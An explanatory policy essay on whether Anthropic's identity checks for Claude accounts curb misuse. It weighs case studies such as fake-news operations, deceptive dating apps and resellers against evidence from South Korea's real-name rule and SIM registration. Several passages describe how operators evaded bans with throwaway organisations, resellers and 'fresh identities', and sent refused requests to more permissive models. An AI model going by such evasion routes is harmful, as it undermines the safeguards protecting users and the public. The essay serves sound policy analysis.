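| More than 20 deceptive dating apps | Throwaway organisations, employees' accounts and resellers | Made new organisations more expensive, if Anthropic verified them |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person with 29 accounts, using the developer platform | A lot, if each person could verify only one account |
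| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | One account | Little beforehand, since a real company could pass |
| A platform for biology researchers in unsupported countries | Resellers and partner services, later also consumer subscriptions | Made it harder to open new subscriptions |
| "Discounted Claude" from a Russian and Ukrainian-speaking group | Customers got a different company's model | Nothing for the customers |

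An ID check is best suited to the Bangladeshi case, in which one person used 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection while producing at least 300 false stories. If they had needed a different identity for each account, the operation would have been much harder, and they may not have had the money or contacts to continue on the same scale.

A Chinese app studio ran a larger business, dating apps that it presented as fully human. It used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April. To stop this with ID checks, Anthropic would have needed to verify the studio's throwaway organisations as well as individual Claude users. Even then, a studio making money from so many people could probably have paid for at least some new identities.

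An ID check would probably not have stopped the French agency, which used a single account to supply around 70 fabricated news websites that published at least 8,913 articles. An employee could presumably have passed the check with their own ID and the agency's real registration number. The verified name might have helped investigators afterwards, but it would not have revealed what the agency planned to publish.

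Resale also limits ID checks, because the person who passes the check may not be the person typing. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. An ID check would have identified the reseller but not the scientist applying for the grant. That may be enough if Anthropic only wants to shut the service down.

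Anthropic banned the biology platform operator's accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to "fresh identities". Anthropic has not said whether the operator used false names or real people's documents, or whether it had asked for ID on any of the accounts, so the case doesn't show that anyone got past an ID check.

Biology also offers one of the best arguments for verifying people before they get access. Some researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead either to new painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic concluded that automated filters cannot reliably detect such a user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. As in the cybersecurity programme, applicants would know about the check in advance. An ID would still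 be only part of the evidence, since in one case Anthropic was concerned that a military institute would carry out the research.

### What happened under South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea ran the best-known experiment with verified identities online. From July 2007, its largest websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, usually by matching their name with their resident registration number. Users could still post under a nickname. In 2009 the government extended the rule to every site with more than 100,000 daily visitors.

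The government compared comments from shortly before and after the rule took effect and reported that the share of malicious comments fell from 15.8% to 13.9%. Jisuk Woo and colleagues (2010) at Seoul National University studied a discussion site and found no significant drop in slander, but the number of people posting, estimated from their internet addresses, fell from 2,585 to 737.

Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti (2012) found a larger effect in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, with swearing and other abusive language falling by as much as 30% overall. People who posted only once or twice changed most, while the heaviest posters hardly changed. All three comparisons were between behaviour before and after the rule, so other events at the time may have influenced the results.

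In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers. Korean websites had collected registration numbers before the 2007 rule, but the rule gave them another reason to do so.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule on 23 August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased and noted that users had moved to foreign websites that did not have to comply. It also held that the rule restricted anonymous speech too severely and exposed people's data to theft.

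These results apply only partly to Claude. The Korean rule covered everyone who posted in public on a large site, whereas Anthropic checks a few people who talk privately with Claude. The Korean studies are also weak evidence on whether a check can make running thousands of fraudulent accounts too expensive, because that is an organised business, while people often write insults on impulse.

The Korean results are better evidence about deterrence. Occasional users reacted most to the ID checks, and the most persistent users reacted least. If the same happened with Claude, the check would mostly deter people who had little reason to misuse it. The breach of the Korean databases is also relevant, although Persona's store of Claude users' documents is probably far smaller.

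Mobile phones are a closer comparison in that criminals use them as a tool. Mexico began requiring buyers of SIM cards to register in 2009 and dropped the rule three years later. The GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, wrote in a 2013 white paper that a policy assessment had found registration did not help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was aimed at. The GSMA isn't a neutral source, because its members have to pay for such schemes.

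### Objections to the checks

One common objection is that ID checks burden honest users while serious criminals find another way in. The time lost is a small part of that burden. If 20,000 people each spent five minutes on a check, they would lose about 1,700 hours in total. The people who suffer most are those the software wrongly rejects, those without a suitable document and anyone whose passport data leaks.

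Anthropic could reply that fraud already harms honest users, since resellers often run on keys stolen from legitimate customers. This is a good reason to check accounts that show signs of resale, but a much weaker one for a "routine" check of someone who has done nothing suspicious.

Another objection is that attackers can switch to other models, and there is good evidence that they do. The biology platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up and turned to an older Claude model and a rival's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

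Switching can still reduce the harm if the other model is less capable. Anthropic described a bird flu researcher who worked only with its weaker models because filters blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. An ID check for access to the strongest models could have a similar effect to those filters. The benefit will shrink as the models that anyone can download improve.

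The objection that people will stop asking sensitive questions is harder to answer. Someone might want to ask Claude about an abortion, an addiction or their immigration status, but decide not to if their passport is linked to the account. No published study appears to have measured this among Claude's users.

The nearest evidence concerns surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Wikipedia had not asked readers for their names, so the feeling that someone might be watching seems to have been enough to deter some of them.

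Most Claude users will never be asked for ID. Paying subscribers have already given Anthropic a payment card, so an ID adds less to what the company knows about them than it would about a free user with an anonymous email address. However, many people wrongly thought that everyone would have to show ID, and people respond to what they believe. Anthropic could reduce unnecessary worry by publishing how many people it checks and why.

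### Whether Anthropic has measured the effect

Anthropic does not appear to have published how much misuse its ID checks have prevented. The number of bans is a poor substitute. It rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), to 11.4 million in the same period a year later. The increase could mean that misuse grew, that Anthropic became better at finding it, or that the same people opened more accounts after each ban. The later total also includes bans from before the ID checks began in mid-April.

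A controlled comparison would be more informative. Anthropic could take accounts with similar signs of resale, ask a random half for ID and treat the rest as it did before April. It could then count how many operators in each group returned, how long their new accounts lasted and how many honest users lost access.
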